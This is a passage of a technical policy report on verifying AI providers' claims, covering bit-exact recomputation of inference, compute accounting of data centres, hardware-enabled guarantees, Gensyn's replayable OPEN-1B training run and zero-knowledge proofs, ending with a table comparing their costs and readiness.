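Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that exact matches are often possible without slowing the service. The verifier needs to know the weights, chip type, software versions, how the provider split the model across chips, and how many requests shared each batch, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment. Given this information, Cankaya's program for ordinary processors reproduced the calculations of four types of NVIDIA chip bit for bit, using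 a model with 4 billion parameters. Outputs varied unpredictably only with certain software for quantized models.

An exact match leaves a dishonest provider much less room. For example, adding undeclared requests to a batch can change the rounding in the other answers. The number of samples a verifier needs depends on the share of false records, f:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

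where k is the number of samples. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, Cankaya's figures imply that checking that many typical answers per day would take about 30 server processors, including a tenfold allowance for imitating the chips.

Recomputing logged answers verifies the model's identity, and the verifier can read the architecture from its copy of the weights. But the provider must trust the verifier with those weights. The log must also be complete, which the verifier has to take on trust because sampling the log cannot reveal answers the provider never recorded.

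### Adding up a data centre's compute

None of these methods establishes how much compute went into training. Compute accounting tries to do so by checking whether a data centre had enough spare capacity for an undeclared training run. The regulator counts the chips and the hours they ran, and the provider declares every workload. A trusted party re-runs random parts of those workloads to confirm that they are real. The regulator then calculates how much of the chips' time they explain:

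chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a large training run, the provider can't have done one there.

Baker and colleagues warn that utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice, is hard to estimate. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second. The provider declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run would take 6.9 million chip-hours, and the remaining hours could perform about 4 × 10^23 further operations. At 50%, it would take only 5.6 million chip-hours, and the rest could perform another 3 × 10^24 operations. A cautious regulator would assume 50%, but an honest provider that reached only 40% would then seem to be hiding more than a million chip-hours.

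*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another source of error. To work out how to change a model's parameters, a chip needs intermediate results from the model's predictions. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. A data centre operator might therefore declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

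A provider could report either number honestly, because the first comes from the formula based on parameters and training tokens and the second from measuring the chips' activity. But the difference between them is larger than the EU's 30% margin. A provider could also claim recomputation that never happened and use the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much recomputation a provider may claim, and comparing the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared workload.

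A provider could also mislabel its workloads. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its compute on serving customers when the whole facility is training one model. A developer could also declare one large run as several unrelated smaller ones. Re-running random segments of training between saved versions of a model should expose many false declarations, but Baker and colleagues note that experiments on this have been limited. They also consider reinforcement learning harder to check, because the model generates training data as it learns.

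Special hardware could keep these records automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Together, these processors could certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. This would suit a legal threshold, but the design still needs years of development.

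Even perfect records cover only the hardware a provider has declared. Developers can split a training run across several sites, so one undeclared data centre could make the compute total too low. A regulator would need other evidence, such as chip sales records or whistleblower reports, to find it.

### OPEN-1B, a training run built to be checked

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a model designed so that anyone can check its training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of the training data and of every addition, so that different types of hardware produce exactly the same numbers. One ordinary computer can then replay any step of a run that used 48 H100 chips.

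Gensyn published all the data and training code for the 80,957-step run, along with a hash for each step and a saved version of the model every 100 steps. An auditor replays a step and compares the resulting hash with the published one. Replaying every step would take one machine far too long, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps.

Auditors who check every step of a training run will have verified its architecture, data and amount of compute. A random sample of steps would be enough to expose a large lie about compute, because the lie would affect many steps. But an auditor who sampled 1% of the steps would miss a single altered step 99% of the time.

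OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and learned from 400 billion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (1.61 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP

California's and New York's thresholds are about 26,000 times higher than the compute used in this run. The difference in scale matters partly because the method slows training. On six servers, standard software trained the same design 5.2 times faster. With a similar slowdown, a leading developer's three-month run would take more than a year. The slowdown was 6.8 times on one server, but it was smaller on six partly because the slow network between servers held back the standard software more. Combining results between servers in a fixed order took 1.1 times as long as the usual method on two servers and 3.5 times as long on six. Nobody knows how this would work with tens of thousands of chips. The run also included no reinforcement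 learning, and the model is dense.

The two accepted ways of estimating compute disagree even with everything published. For 48 chips, each running for 27.8 days at about 5% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the EU's hardware formula gives 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50% more than the other formula. The 5% is rounded and may not reflect the time spent on hashing, which took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step.

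Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software library to perform the calculations correctly. Replaying the steps would not reveal compute that a developer used elsewhere to generate training data, and the EU's rules may require the developer to count that compute.

A developer of closed models could let a regulator replay training steps on a secure computer without publishing its data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs of training could eventually help too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested one on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and proving a 512-token challenge took about two minutes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 29 billion 512-token pieces, so a regulator could check only a tiny sample.

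### Cost and readiness compared with black-box testing

An authority that already holds a model's weights could start recomputing sampled answers now, and would detect smaller changes than black-box substitution tests can. Attestation would be better for continuous checks because it covers every answer with little overhead, provided nobody has tampered with the chips. To check claims about training compute, a regulator still has to rely mainly on the provider's documents and staff.

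| Method | Claim it can verify | Measured cost | Readiness | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box identity test | Identity | Often under $1 per service | In use, mainly on open models | The reference model |
| Attestation | Identity; architecture, if the regulator has inspected the weights | 1% to 3% of throughput when well configured | Available, but vulnerable to physical attacks | The chip maker and the chips' physical security |
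| Cryptographic proof of inference | Identity and architecture | 41 to 50 times the original computation for Sable | Research systems, tested on up to 401 billion parameters | The initial commitment to a model |
| Recomputation | Identity and settings; architecture, from the weights | One prefill pass per sampled answer | Working tools, tested mainly on 8 to 30 billion parameters | The holder of the weights and the completeness of the log |
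| Compute accounting | Training compute | No measured figure | Proposed, with some parts tested | The completeness of the declared hardware |
| Replayable training | Training compute, architecture and data | About 5 times slower training | One model with 1.6 billion parameters | The software library and the absence of undeclared work |
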